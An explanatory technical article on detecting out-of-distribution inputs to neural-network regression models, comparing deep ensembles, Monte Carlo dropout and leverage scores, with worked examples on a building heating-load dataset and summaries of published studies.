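# Detecting out-of-distribution inputs with neural-network uncertainty: ensembles, Monte Carlo dropout and leverage scores compared

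## What does it mean for a neural network to flag an unfamiliar input?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means recognising inputs that differ from a machine-learning model's training data. A neural network returns an answer for any input in the right format, and the answer looks the same whether or not the input resembles the training data. An OOD detector gives each input a numerical score and flags those with high scores. Engineers can then check the predictions for flagged inputs another way, such as with a slower but more exact simulation.

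The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Energy Efficiency* dataset (2012) describes 768 simulated buildings, which Athanasios Tsanas and Angeliki Xifara generated from 12 basic shapes by varying the glazing, orientation and other properties. Each row lists eight features of a building, such as its surface area, height and relative compactness, along with its heating and cooling loads. Suppose an engineer trains a network to predict heating load using buildings of eleven of the shapes, and then enters a building of the twelfth. The network still returns a heating load. The prediction may be nearly right, if the twelfth shape behaves much like the others, or it may be badly wrong, and the engineer can't tell which from the prediction alone.

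*Modelling the error structure in Urban Building Energy Models* (2025) reports a test of this kind using a Gaussian process, a statistical model that attaches an error margin to each prediction. The researchers trained the model without energy-efficient buildings and then applied it to them, which they describe as a shift to an unseen domain.

Predicting a continuous quantity such as heating load is called regression, and predicting a category is called classification. The network learns from training data, which are examples with known answers. Held-out data come from the same source, but the engineer sets them aside during training and uses them afterwards to check the predictions. Between its input and output, the network has one or more hidden layers, each made of many units. A unit multiplies its incoming numbers by a set of weights, adds up the results and applies a simple function,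 such as replacing a negative total with zero. The result is the unit's activation. The output layer combines the activations of the last hidden layer into a prediction, and training adjusts the weights until the predictions on the training data come close to the known answers. The network computes a prediction for a cathedral in the same way as for a house, even if the training data contain only houses. Good accuracy on held-out data does not show that the prediction for the cathedral is reliable, because the held-out buildings come from the same source as the training data and therefore have the same gaps.

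### Inputs inside and outside the distribution

An input is in-distribution if it comes from the distribution that produced the training data, meaning the same source with the same mix of cases, and out-of-distribution (OOD) otherwise. In the university lecture notes *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Valdenegro-Toro (2026) adds that OOD inputs differ in difficulty. Those far from the training data are easy to detect, while those close to its edge are easily mistaken for familiar cases. Training data can also have holes, so an input may be OOD even when training examples surround it.

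A simple range check is not enough, partly because it misses holes in the training data. Pequignot, Yeganehparast and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit Variational Inference*, suggest such a check as a first step, rejecting any input that falls outside a box drawn around the training data before looking at the model's uncertainty. In the energy table, a compact building has little surface for its volume. A record that combined the table's highest compactness with its largest surface area would pass the range check on both features, though no building in the table resembles it.

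Being OOD is different from being wrongly predicted, and some researchers would rather detect wrong predictions. Lu and Ishwaran (2025), in *General OOD Detection via Model-aware and Subspace-aware Variable Priority*, reserve the term "functionally OOD" for inputs where the relationship between features and outcome has changed in a region that the model relies on. On their view, an unusual value in an irrelevant feature is harmless. For example, if orientation had no effect on heating load, the model could still predict the load of a building with an unfamiliar orientation.

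Networks are often no less accurate on OOD inputs than on familiar ones. For *MOOD*, a benchmark on predicting the properties of materials, Yu, Pasarkar and Dieng (2026) kept groups of materials out of training according to their composition or crystal structure and labelled those groups OOD. Across 264 combinations of task, network type and excluded group, the networks' average error was higher on the OOD group in only 153. In the other 111, a perfect OOD detector would have warned users away from predictions that were on average no worse than usual.

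### Two kinds of uncertainty

A model's uncertainty is a natural source for a warning score, but only the epistemic kind is relevant to unfamiliar inputs. Epistemic uncertainty comes from limited knowledge of the right model, so more data can reduce it. The other kind, aleatoric uncertainty, comes from noise in the outcome, which more data of the same kind cannot reduce.

Valdenegro-Toro (2021), in *Teaching Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning through Use Cases*, separates the two using a problem with one input, x. The outcomes follow the curve sin(x) plus random noise, and the training inputs run from −π to π, or about −3.14 to 3.14. The noise's standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, grows from about 0.006 at the left end of the training range to 0.14 at the right end. Students train five networks on these data, each of which outputs a prediction and an estimate of the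 noise around it.

At x = 3 the noise is close to its largest. A thousand more training points there would help the networks estimate the curve more precisely but leave individual outcomes as scattered as before, so this uncertainty is aleatoric. At x = 5 there are no training points. The five networks agree closely between −π and π, where the same data constrain all of them, but their predictions diverge beyond π, where no data constrain them. This spread is epistemic uncertainty, and training points around x = 5 would remove most of it there.

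A warning score based on the noise estimate would therefore flag x = 3, where the network may already be about as accurate as any predictor could be. The noise estimate would also be of little use at x = 5, because there it is itself an extrapolation. Disagreement among the five predictions identifies the right region, which is the argument for using epistemic uncertainty as a warning score. *probly* (2026), a paper on uncertainty-aware machine learning, calls an input from a never-seen distribution "the prototypical case of ignorance". However, *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) disputes that epistemic uncertainty measures unfamiliarity at all.

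Some problems have almost no aleatoric uncertainty. In *Using Bayesian deep learning approaches for uncertainty-aware building energy surrogate models*, Westermann and Evins (2020) trained a network to imitate a building simulator. The simulator always returns the same result for the same design, so they treated all of the network's uncertainty as epistemic.

### From a score to a warning

Every detector computes a score for the input. A higher score means that the input looks less familiar, and the detector flags any input whose score is above a threshold.

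Practitioners avoid training a second network to recognise OOD examples because, as Valdenegro-Toro's lecture notes explain, such a network does well on the kinds of OOD data in its training set but fails on other kinds, which are practically unlimited. So the threshold usually has to come from familiar data alone. One option is to set it at a chosen percentile of the scores of in-distribution inputs. At the 95th percentile, 95% of those inputs score at or below the cutoff. The inputs should be held out from training, because a network has already adapted to its training examples and their scores tend to be too low.

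Two rates describe how a threshold performs. The false-alarm rate is the share of in-distribution inputs that the detector flags, and the detection rate is the share of OOD inputs that it flags. The table below shows invented scores for five held-out buildings of the familiar shapes and five buildings of the absent shape.

| Building | Type | Score | Flag at threshold 0.6 | Flag at threshold 1.4 |
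|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | In-distribution | 0.2 | No | No |
| B | In-distribution | 0.3 | No | No |
| C | OOD | 0.4 | No | No |
| D | In-distribution | 0.5 | No | No |
| E | In-distribution | 0.6 | No | No |
| F | OOD | 0.9 | Yes | No |
| G | OOD | 1.1 | Yes | No |
| H | In-distribution | 1.4 | Yes | No |
| I | OOD | 1.8 | Yes | Yes |
| J | OOD | 2.6 | Yes | Yes |

The 80th-percentile threshold is 0.6, because four of the five in-distribution buildings score 0.6 or less. It flags four of the five OOD buildings, a detection rate of 80%, but also flags in-distribution building H, a false-alarm rate of 20%. Raising the threshold to 1.4, the highest in-distribution score, removes the false alarm but cuts the detection rate to 40%. Neither threshold flags building C, because it scores lower than three of the five in-distribution buildings.

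The percentile roughly fixes the false-alarm rate in advance, as long as new in-distribution inputs resemble the held-out inputs and there are far more than five held-out inputs. It does not fix the detection rate, which depends on the kind of OOD input.

To compare scores without choosing a threshold, researchers mostly use the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The curve plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate as the threshold is lowered. The area under it equals the probability that a random OOD input scores higher than a random in-distribution input, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The five OOD and five in-distribution buildings in the table form 25 pairs. Building C outscores two of the in-distribution buildings, F and G outscore four each, and I and J outscore all five. The OOD building therefore scores higher in 20 of the 25 pairs, which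 gives an AUROC of 0.80.

Even with a very high AUROC, the uncertainty scores of familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap somewhat. In one of Valdenegro-Toro's examples, the uncertainty of a network trained on handwritten digits separated digits from pictures of clothing with an AUROC of 0.97. Some of the clothing still received very low uncertainty, and some badly formed digits received high uncertainty.

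The response to a flag depends on the application. Westermann and Evins proposed sending flagged designs back to the simulator, which needed about 2 minutes and 10 seconds for each. They set the threshold at the 90th percentile of the uncertainties on 3,000 test designs, which flagged 300. Simulating those 300 would take about 11 hours, compared with 108 hours for all 3,000. For heating from a gas furnace, nine in ten of the network's predictions were within 24.9% of the simulator's result before flagging, and within 18.9% once the flagged designs were removed. However, the test designs came from the same range as the training data, so the result shows that high uncertainty went with large errors on familiar kinds of building, but not whether the same score would pick out an unfamiliar kind.

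### Why regression needs its own scores

Most OOD detectors were first developed for image classification, where the network's output already contains something like a confidence. A classifier usually ends in a softmax, which turns its raw outputs into one probability per class that together sum to one. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) used the largest of these probabilities as a confidence score. It tended to be higher for correctly classified images than for OOD images, which was enough for a usable detector. Later methods rescaled the class outputs or combined them in other ways.

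A regression network that predicts a heating load of 21 has no other classes to compare that prediction with. Some regression networks, like the five networks in the sine example, have a second output for the spread around the prediction, but that output is fitted to the noise in the training data, so it describes aleatoric uncertainty.

Some detectors designed for classifiers can also be applied to a network that estimates a quantity, if its output is structured like a classifier's. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a benchmark built around image classifiers, includes a network that estimates a person's age from a photograph of the face. The network's output has much the same structure as a classifier's, so the benchmark applies three classifier detectors to it without modification, but it reports that their performance was not very satisfying. A network that outputs a single number lacks the structure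 these detectors use.

One way around this problem is to use the activations of the last hidden layer, which regression networks also have, instead of the output. Yu and colleagues tried this with 15 detectors, many of them from image classification, on networks that predict the properties of materials. One detector, ViM, normally combines a measurement on the activations with one on the class outputs, and they had to leave out the second. Averaged over the 264 combinations, the detectors' AUROCs ranged from about 0.50 to 0.53, which is close to guessing. Yu and colleagues point out that training for regression does not arrange the activations around class boundaries, as training a classifier often does. That can only be part of the explanation, because simple classifiers they trained on the same activations with the correct OOD labels averaged only 0.54. In many cases, the activations seem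 to have contained little information about whether an input was OOD.

These detectors all used the activations of a single trained network, and the benchmark did not test scores based on epistemic uncertainty. Lu and Ishwaran note that work on regression has largely focused on such scores.

Two of the main candidate methods for regression score an input by how much the predictions for it vary. A deep ensemble is several networks trained separately on the same task from different random starting weights, and its score is the disagreement among their predictions. *Comparative Evaluation of Applicability Domain Definition Methods for Regression Models* (Khurshid and colleagues, 2024) treats this disagreement as a sign that an input lies outside the region where predictions are reliable. Monte Carlo (MC) dropout, which Westermann and Evins's building study used for its warnings, runs one network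 many times on the same input with random units switched off and measures how much the predictions vary.

Leverage is a measure from classical statistics. *A Method for Controlling Extrapolation when Visualizing and Optimizing the Prediction Profiles* (2022) uses it to measure how far a new input lies from the centre of the training data, and *Leverage-Weighted Conformal Prediction* (2026) applies it to neural networks by measuring that distance in the activations of the last hidden layer. No published study appears to have tested ensembles, Monte Carlo dropout and leverage on the same neural networks at several thresholds, so any ranking of the three has to rely on partial comparisons.

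## How does disagreement within an ensemble become a warning score?

Researchers have long combined models into ensembles because the average prediction tends to be more accurate than a single model's. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) proposed using ensembles of neural networks to estimate uncertainty as well.

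### Computing the score

For the heating-load problem, the procedure has five steps.

1. Choose the number of networks, M. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues recommend five.
2. Give each network its own random starting weights and train it on the whole training set, with the examples in its own random order.
3. Enter the new building into every network and record the M predictions.
4. Take the mean of the predictions as the ensemble's answer and their standard deviation as the score.
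5. Flag the building if the score exceeds a threshold, such as the 95th percentile of the scores of held-out buildings.

Suppose five networks predict heating loads of 10.1, 9.9, 10.0, 10.2 and 9.8 for one building. The ensemble returns their mean, 10, as its prediction. The squared deviations from the mean add up to 0.10. Dividing by four, one less than the number of networks, gives a variance of 0.025 and a standard deviation of 0.16, which is the warning score. For a second building, the networks predict 7, 9, 12, 14 and 8. The mean is again 10, but the squared deviations add up to 34, so the score is 2.9, about 18 times as high. A detector with a threshold of 0.5 would flag only the second building.

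An older way to make the networks differ is bagging, which trains each one on a resampled version of the data. The engineer draws N times at random from a table of N examples, putting each example back after drawing it. The chance that a given example appears at least once is 1 − (1 − 1/N)^N, which is about 63% when N is large. With a table of 768 buildings, the engineer would train each network on about 486 different ones.

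Bagging suits models whose training always ends at the same solution, because only a change of data can make such models differ. Neural networks don't need it, since they usually reach different solutions from different starting weights, and training each one on fewer examples makes it less accurate. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that bagging made their results worse. In tests that included image classification, *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) finds that randomness in training contributed more to epistemic uncertainty than the choice of data did. An ensemble trained on the full data therefore seems to miss only the smaller source of uncertainty, though the choice of data could matter more for a table with only a few hundred rows.

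### Separating disagreement from noise

Each network can also have a second output that estimates the noise variance. Write μ for a network's prediction, σ² for its noise variance and y for the known answer. For each training example, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues minimise the negative log-likelihood (NLL), which is, apart from a constant,

½ log σ² + (y − μ)² / 2σ².

A larger σ² shrinks the penalty for a wrong prediction but increases the first term, so the best value of σ² is the typical squared error for that kind of input.

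An ensemble of such networks has M predictions, μ₁ to μ_M, and M noise variances. If μ̄ is the mean prediction, the ensemble's total variance is

(1/M) Σ σₘ² + (1/M) Σ (μₘ − μ̄)².

*Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble* (Blørstad, Mostein and colleagues, 2026) labels the first term aleatoric and the second epistemic. The second term is the squared disagreement score, except that it divides by M instead of M − 1. This scales every score by the same factor, so the same inputs exceed a percentile threshold.

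The second term is the one to use for OOD detection, because the first can be large enough to hide differences in it. Suppose the first building above is of a familiar but noisy type, with an average noise variance of 9, and the second is of an unfamiliar type for which the networks estimate a noise variance of 1. The total variance is 9 + 0.02 = 9.02 for the familiar building and 1 + 6.8 = 7.8 for the unfamiliar one, so a detector based on the total would give the familiar building the higher warning score. The second term alone ranks them correctly, with 0.02 for the familiar building and 6.8 for the unfamiliar one.

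An error margin around the prediction should still use the total. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained networks on 20 points from the curve y = x³, with noise of standard deviation 3. Margins based only on the spread of five ordinary networks were worse than margins from networks that had also learned to estimate the noise. This is sometimes a reason to distrust plain disagreement as an error margin, but a warning score doesn't need to capture how far outcomes scatter around the prediction.

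### Why the networks diverge, and why they may not

As in the sine example, the networks agree where the training data constrain them and can disagree elsewhere, because many different curves fit the same training examples. *Deep Out-of-Distribution Uncertainty Quantification via Weight Entropy Maximization* (de Mathelin, Deheeger and colleagues, 2023) describes epistemic uncertainty as the range of predictions across all networks that fit the data acceptably. A deep ensemble is a small sample of those networks.

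They illustrate this with 100 training points in two clusters along a line. The predictions of a five-network ensemble spread more widely away from the clusters than within them, which is what a detector needs. But much of the true curve away from the clusters lay outside the ensemble's error margins, so the spread showed where the networks were extrapolating but understated how wrong they could be.

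A linear model is the easiest place to see why ensemble members disagree. Suppose each member predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and the only training example has features (1, 0) and answer 10. Training moves w₁ to 10 in every member. It leaves w₂ at its random starting value, which differs between members, because x₂ is zero in the example and w₂ therefore has no effect on the error. For an input of (1, 3), the members predict 10 + 3w₂ and disagree. For (5, 0), they all predict 50, even though this input is farther from the training example than (1, 3) is. Disagreement in this model depends on how far the input extends in the direction absent from the training data, not on how far it extends in the direction that is present.

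Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves the general result for noise-free linear models with more weights than training examples. If the starting weights have standard deviation α, the variance of the predictions is α² times the squared length of the part of the input outside the span of the training inputs. In simulations with 60 weights and 20 examples, ensembles of 256 members matched the formula with a median error of 1.9%. Young objects that the size of the disagreement therefore depends on α, a setting the engineer chooses, and not on how much is unknown. This matters less for a warning score, because doubling α in the linear model doubles every standard deviation, including those that set the percentile threshold, so the same inputs are flagged.

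Young also describes a case in which disagreement almost disappears. The correct label depended mostly on a coin flip that the available data never revealed, so the best possible prediction was a hedge between the two outcomes, and all eight networks learned it. Between 10 and 30,000 training steps, their measured disagreement fell from 0.231 to 0.00035, while the true epistemic uncertainty stayed at 0.368. This requires training that leads every network to the same answer for the unfamiliar input, as can happen when researchers train networks across many simulated problems. Young considers the linear case closer to an ordinary deep ensemble trained on one dataset.

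The members of an ordinary ensemble can be too similar. They usually share one architecture and start from small random weights, and many engineers also use weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small. De Mathelin and colleagues argue that these practices exclude networks with large weights, which may fit the data equally well but extrapolate differently. Tuning on held-out data doesn't correct the problem, because those data contain no unfamiliar inputs on which greater diversity would help.

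*Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) reports that disagreement failed as a warning in ensembles of graph neural networks, which process data about connected items. The ensemble members started independently but converged to very similar predictions, and they continued to agree on shifted inputs where their errors grew. In regression, the estimated noise variance was far larger than the disagreement between members.

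Results on tabular data are mixed. Blørstad and colleagues trained ensembles of ten networks on 20,640 rows of Californian housing data and on data from 442 diabetes patients. To create a shift, they picked the two most influential features in each dataset and moved every row in the top or bottom 2.5% of either feature from the training set to the test set. On the housing data, the average epistemic variance rose from 0.001 on an ordinary test set to 0.386 on the shifted one. On the diabetes data, it rose only from less than 0.0005 to 0.001. These averages don't show how well the score separates familiar rows from extreme ones, because the shifted test sets contain both.

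Unlike an ensemble's uncertainty, a Gaussian process's uncertainty is by design a function of distance from the training data. *Quantifying Out-of-Training Uncertainty of Neural-Network based Turbulence Closures* (2025) draws this contrast in a regression problem from fluid dynamics, where the ensemble's uncertainty outside the training region came only from differences between its members' predictions. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), which studies networks that stand in for engineering simulations, concludes that users have to check by experiment whether an ensemble's members diverge on unfamiliar inputs.

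### Forcing the networks apart

de Mathelin, Deheeger and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Anti-Regularized Ensembles provide reliable out-of-distribution uncertainty quantification*, tried to produce the missing divergence by reversing weight decay. Their method, DARE, rewards large weights. During training, each network minimises

training loss − λ × (average of log θ² over all weights θ).

The switch λ is 1 when the training loss is at or below a chosen limit and 0 when it is above. The weights grow until the loss exceeds the limit. Growth then stops until training brings the loss back down to the limit.

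The idea is that large weights can remain after training only on units that the training data barely activate, because there they hardly affect the fit. An unfamiliar input that does activate such a unit sends a large signal through the network. The large weights differ from one network to the next, so the networks' predictions for that input differ too.

For linear models, de Mathelin and colleagues showed that, under their assumptions, the variance of each weight across the ensemble is c/s² − θ², or zero if that is negative. Here s² is the average squared value of the feature in the training data, θ is the correct weight, and c grows with the error that the engineer tolerates. A feature's contribution to the disagreement is this variance times the square of its value in the new input. If θ is close to zero, the same input value contributes about 100 times as much for a feature with an s²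 of 0.01 as for one with an s² of 1. When the features are uncorrelated, the resulting score resembles leverage.

Their regression test was counting vehicles in traffic-camera images. A network pretrained on other images converted each picture into features, and ensembles of five small networks predicted the count from them. The researchers tried three kinds of shift: cameras absent from training, pictures in which a large bus hid much of the scene, and pictures taken later on a day when rain set in. They set the loss limit at 1.25 times the ordinary ensemble's loss on held-out data. The table gives the average NLL over five runs. Lower is better, and NLL heavily penalises confident wrong predictions.

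| Shift | Ordinary ensemble, shifted images | DARE, shifted images | Ordinary ensemble, familiar images | DARE, familiar images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New cameras | 6.04 | 3.64 | 1.03 | 1.18 |
| Large bus | 3.66 | 2.99 | 0.89 | 1.06 |
| Rain | 2.25 | 2.33 | 1.25 | 1.27 |

DARE clearly helped on new cameras and large buses but did modestly worse on familiar images. In the rain, it made no difference beyond the variation between runs. The labels may partly explain this. In their paper on weight entropy, de Mathelin and colleagues point out that water drops on the lens hid many cars and that the human annotator counted only the visible ones. An ensemble that confidently reproduces this undercount therefore gets a better NLL than one that widens its margins in response to the shift.

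These regression results measure the quality of the error margins, not whether the score separates shifted images from familiar ones. de Mathelin and colleagues tested detection only in classification. Applying DARE directly to classifiers failed at first, partly because the softmax turned large outputs into high confidence, so they replaced the usual classification loss with squared error. With pictures of clothing as the familiar data and handwritten digits as the OOD data, an ordinary ensemble reached an AUROC of 0.63 with the usual loss and 0.93 with squared error. DARE reached 0.97, so most of the gain came from the change of loss. In a harder test with two similar collections of photographs, DARE scored 0.83 and the ordinary ensemble 0.86.

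DARE works best on fully connected networks, in which every unit receives input from all units in the previous layer. Its training can also become numerically unstable if the weights grow too large.

### The cost, and cheaper substitutes

An ensemble of M networks takes M times the computation and storage of one network, in both training and prediction. Training the networks in parallel on several machines takes less time but the same total computation. The increase hardly matters for small tables of data. Blørstad and colleagues' network for the housing data had 1,410 adjustable parameters, and ten of them had 14,100. For an image classifier with 11.2 million parameters, *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues, 2026) reports a training time of 15 minutes for one network and 1 hour 15 minutes for an ensemble of four.

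Training fewer networks saves money but makes the score noisier. If the predictions of all possible members followed a bell curve, a standard deviation computed from five of them would typically be off by about a third, and one computed from ten by about a quarter. Some of the difference between two inputs' scores is therefore due to which networks the engineer happened to train.

Monte Carlo dropout needs much less training than an ensemble of separate networks because it draws varied predictions from a single network, in effect an ensemble with shared weights. BatchEnsemble also shares weights but keeps a fixed set of distinct members. In each layer, all members use the same weight matrix, but each has its own two short lists of numbers, one to rescale the layer's inputs and one to rescale its outputs. A layer with 32 inputs and 32 outputs has 1,024 weights, so ten separate networks would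 need 10,240. Ten BatchEnsemble members need the 1,024 shared weights plus 64 numbers each, or 1,664 in total.

Two studies from January 2026 reached opposite conclusions about BatchEnsemble. Blørstad and colleagues concluded that it matched deep ensembles on tables and time series, and on the housing data it used 3,704 parameters instead of 14,100. Zamyatin and colleagues trained four-member ensembles to classify photographs and used pictures of house numbers as OOD inputs. BatchEnsemble's AUROC was 0.888, compared with 0.924 for a deep ensemble and 0.893 for a single network. On a simpler task with handwritten digits, its members had almost identical weights and predictions. BatchEnsemble also saved little training time, taking 1 hour 1 minute, because every member still had to process all the training data.

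Blørstad and colleagues suggest that the kind of network used for images leaves BatchEnsemble less room for diversity. They acknowledge that this does not explain the digit result, which came from a fully connected network like their own. The studies conflict partly because they measured different things. Blørstad and colleagues based their verdict mainly on prediction error and the quality of the error margins. Their figures for disagreement are less favourable to BatchEnsemble. Under the housing shift, its epistemic variance rose from 0.001 to 0.073, about a fifth of the deep ensemble's 0.386. That large rise might still be enough for a detector, but they did not report an AUROC. Zamyatin and colleagues did, but they computed it from the classifier's highest class probability rather than disagreement. Neither study directly tested BatchEnsemble's disagreement as an OOD score for regression.

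A last-layer ensemble shares even more of the network. Its members are small output layers, called heads, which each make a prediction from the activations of the same last hidden layer. The heads tend to converge on the same function, which leaves no disagreement to measure. *Covariance Last-Layer Ensembles* (Gillis, Spadon and colleagues, 2026) gave each head a few activations of its own and added a penalty to the training loss whenever the activations of different heads rose and fell together. The method was tested only on classifiers. With ten heads on a small image network, the variance between predictions was 0.0093, compared with 0.00005 for heads whose weights, instead of activations, had been pushed apart, and 0.0221 for ten separate networks.

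More disagreement improved detection only when the underlying network was good. On two strong image classifiers with 32 heads, using the covariance penalty instead of pushing the weights apart raised the AUROC for very different images from 0.892 to 0.912 and from 0.922 to 0.946. On the small network, where the penalty had greatly increased the variance, the AUROC fell from 0.679 to 0.605. Too strong a penalty also made detection worse on the strong classifiers. On the first strong classifier, a simple measure of distance to the nearest training examples, computed on the same activations, reached 0.934, higher than any of the last-layer ensembles.

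All the heads receive the same activations, so if an unfamiliar input produces the same activations as a familiar one, each head gives the same output for both. This could be a serious problem in regression. In the materials networks that Yu and colleagues tested, the last hidden layer often carried little information about whether an input was OOD, and no penalty on the heads can restore information that the layer has lost. Separately trained networks, by contrast, might lose different information.

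## What does Monte Carlo dropout measure?

Monte Carlo (MC) dropout reuses dropout, a technique that engineers introduced to stop networks from fitting their training examples too closely.

During training, dropout switches off each unit in a chosen layer with probability p by setting its activation to zero. It divides the remaining activations by 1 − p to keep the average signal to the next layer the same. The pattern of units that stay on is called the mask. Dropout keeps drawing new masks throughout training, so the network can't rely too heavily on any one unit. Dropout is normally off after training, so the network returns the same prediction each time it receives the same input.

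### Computing the score

Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, proposed leaving dropout on. For the heating-load problem, the procedure has three steps.

1. Enter the building into the trained network T times, with new random masks each time, and record the predictions ŷ₁ to ŷ_T.
2. Use their mean, ȳ = (1/T) Σ ŷₜ, as the answer.
3. Use their variance, (1/T) Σ (ŷₜ − ȳ)², as the warning score, and flag the building if it exceeds the threshold.

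Gal and Ghahramani add a constant to the variance to account for noise in the outcomes, which gives a full error margin. The constant raises every building's score equally, so the same buildings exceed a percentile threshold with or without it. They used 1,000 passes to draw smooth plots but found that ten gave a reasonable estimate.

### The Bayesian interpretation

Gal and Ghahramani justify MC dropout as approximate Bayesian inference. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of one fixed value for each. The distribution before training is the prior, and updating it with the data gives the posterior. If networks drawn from the posterior give very different predictions for an input, epistemic uncertainty is high for that input. Computing the exact posterior is impractical for most networks, so variational inference searches a simpler family of distributions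 for the closest match.

In the dropout family of distributions, the weights leaving each unit either all keep their trained values or all become zero. Gal and Ghahramani showed that ordinary dropout training in effect searches this family for the closest match to the posterior of a deep Gaussian process, a model built from layers of Gaussian processes. The result holds when dropout is applied before every layer of weights and the weight decay matches the prior, the noise level and the number of training examples. Even then, the closest match may be a poor approximation to the posterior.

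Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021) argue in *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?* that MC dropout is not Bayesian. They fitted a model with ten weights to data from a known curve. Ten weights allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 masks, so MC dropout could produce only 1,024 different curves. None of these was the true curve, so MC dropout gave the true curve a probability of zero, whereas standard Gaussian approximations gave it a positive probability density. The positions of the curves depended on which weights were set to zero, not on how uncertain the model should have been.

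*Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) proved that duplicating the whole training set leaves the distribution of dropout predictions unchanged. A posterior would narrow, because the copies would count as more evidence. The proof assumes that the drop rate and weight decay stay fixed. Gal and Ghahramani's formula reduces weight decay as the number of examples grows, but it does not adjust the drop rate.

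A detector can work without an accurate posterior, as long as unfamiliar inputs get higher scores than familiar ones. *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022) reports that its MC dropout scores fell in a narrow range, but notes that they might still be good enough where only their order matters. Whether that order is sensible depends on what makes the variance higher for one input than for another.

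### The variance when dropout acts on one layer

The variance has an exact formula if dropout acts only on the last hidden layer. Let a_j be the activation of unit j, w_j its output weight and b a constant. Let z_j be 1 if the unit stays on and 0 if dropout switches it off. The prediction on one pass is

f = b + Σ w_j a_j z_j / (1 − p).

Each z_j has mean 1 − p and variance p(1 − p). Dividing z_j by 1 − p divides its variance by (1 − p)², which leaves p/(1 − p). Dropout treats the units independently, so their variances add up:

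Var(f) = p/(1 − p) × Σ (w_j a_j)².

For two units with weights (2, 1), activations (1, 1), a drop probability of 0.1 and b = 0, the variance is 0.1/0.9 × (2² + 1²) = 0.56. Computing it directly from all four dropout masks gives the same answer.

| Units left on | Probability | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.81 | 3.33 |
| First only | 0.09 | 2.22 |
| Second only | 0.09 | 1.11 |
| Neither | 0.01 | 0 |

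The mean of these predictions is 3, the same as without dropout, and their variance is 0.56.

The weights are fixed after training, so only the activations differ between inputs. Doubling both activations raises the variance to 2.22, and halving them lowers it to 0.14. The formula has no term for how many training examples lay nearby. If the two activations were roughly equal for every training building, a new building with activations (1.1, 0.4) would have an unfamiliar combination, but its variance would be 0.1/0.9 × (2.2² + 0.4²), which is again 0.56. Leverage, by contrast, depends on which combinations occurred in training.

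The training data affect the dropout score only through the weights. Postels, Ferroni and colleagues (2019), in *Sampling-free Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation Using Approximated Variance Propagation*, explain why this may be enough: the network learns to compensate for dropout's noise on the training data but not elsewhere. The last-layer case makes the mechanism explicit. For a training example with known answer y, the squared error averaged over all masks is

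(y − f̄)² + p/(1 − p) × Σ (w_j a_j)²,

where f̄ is the mean prediction. The second term is the warning score itself, so training pushes the score down on training inputs. As in the DARE ensembles, units that are rarely active in training can keep large weights, so an unfamiliar input that activates one gets a high score. But an unfamiliar input that activates only the usual units, and no more strongly than usual, gets an ordinary score.

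Postels and colleagues tested a network with dropout before its last layer on a noisy sine curve, with training inputs from 0 to 20. The standard deviation of its predictions increased outside that range, as out-of-distribution detection requires. Gal and Ghahramani saw a similar increase when they extrapolated carbon dioxide measurements from the Mauna Loa observatory, but only with ReLU units, which replace negative inputs with zero and leave positive ones unchanged. With tanh units, whose activations lie between −1 and 1, the uncertainty stayed bounded. Gal and Ghahramani attribute the difference to the different Gaussian processes that the two networks approximate. A simpler explanation, based on the last-layer formula, is that bounded activations limit the variance.

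Verdoja and Kyrki (2020), in *Notes on the Behavior of MC Dropout*, studied an even simpler network, with 500 units that were always equally active, trained to predict a single quantity with an average of 10. According to their derivation, the MC dropout variance depends on the number of units, the drop rate and the square of that average, but not on the number of training examples or the noise in them. In their experiment, increasing the noise's standard deviation from 1 to 10 raised the variance only from 0.058 to 0.076, while increasing the drop rate from 0.2 to 0.5 raised it from 0.058 to 0.214.

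They also found larger variances at larger outputs in networks with several layers. For heating loads, the variance could therefore flag ordinary buildings with high loads and miss strange ones with low loads. However, these multi-layer networks had no constant b in the output layer. When Verdoja and Kyrki included b and trained on outcomes with a constant average, the network set the other weights to zero and put the whole prediction into b, and the variance disappeared. The link between variance and output size may therefore be weaker in ordinary regression networks, which usually include b.

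### Dropout in several layers

When dropout acts on an earlier layer, its noise passes through the rest of the network before reaching the output. Postels and colleagues approximate the result by following the variance forward one layer at a time. For dropout in one earlier layer, this gives roughly

Var(f) ≈ p/(1 − p) × Σ (g_j a_j)²,

where g_j is the change in the prediction per small change in activation a_j. In the last hidden layer, g_j is just the fixed weight w_j. In earlier layers it varies with the input, so large activations don't necessarily produce a high score. Verdoja and Kyrki likewise note that non-linear layers after the last dropout layer can weaken the link with output size, and they suggest keeping dropout to the inner layers when outputs vary widely.

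With more layers, the variance still depends only on the input, the trained weights and the drop rates, so it doesn't directly measure how much training data is nearby. But extra layers allow more complicated patterns of uncertainty, which matters for holes in the training data. *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Foong, Burt and colleagues, 2019) proves that a network with one hidden layer can't give a hole a higher variance than the data on both sides of it. The proof assumes units that replace negative totals with zero, and no dropout on the inputs. Along a straight line through the input space, each squared activation is then zero up to some point and rises ever more steeply after it, or the reverse. The variance is a sum of such curves, so it can dip between two points but can't bulge upwards. If it is 0.1 at two clusters of buildings, it is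 at most 0.1 anywhere on the line between them.

Foong and colleagues confirmed this by training a network with 50 hidden units on two clusters of points. MC dropout was as confident between the clusters as at them. A Gaussian process and a much more exact form of Bayesian inference were both much less certain in the gap, so dropout caused the failure, not the network.

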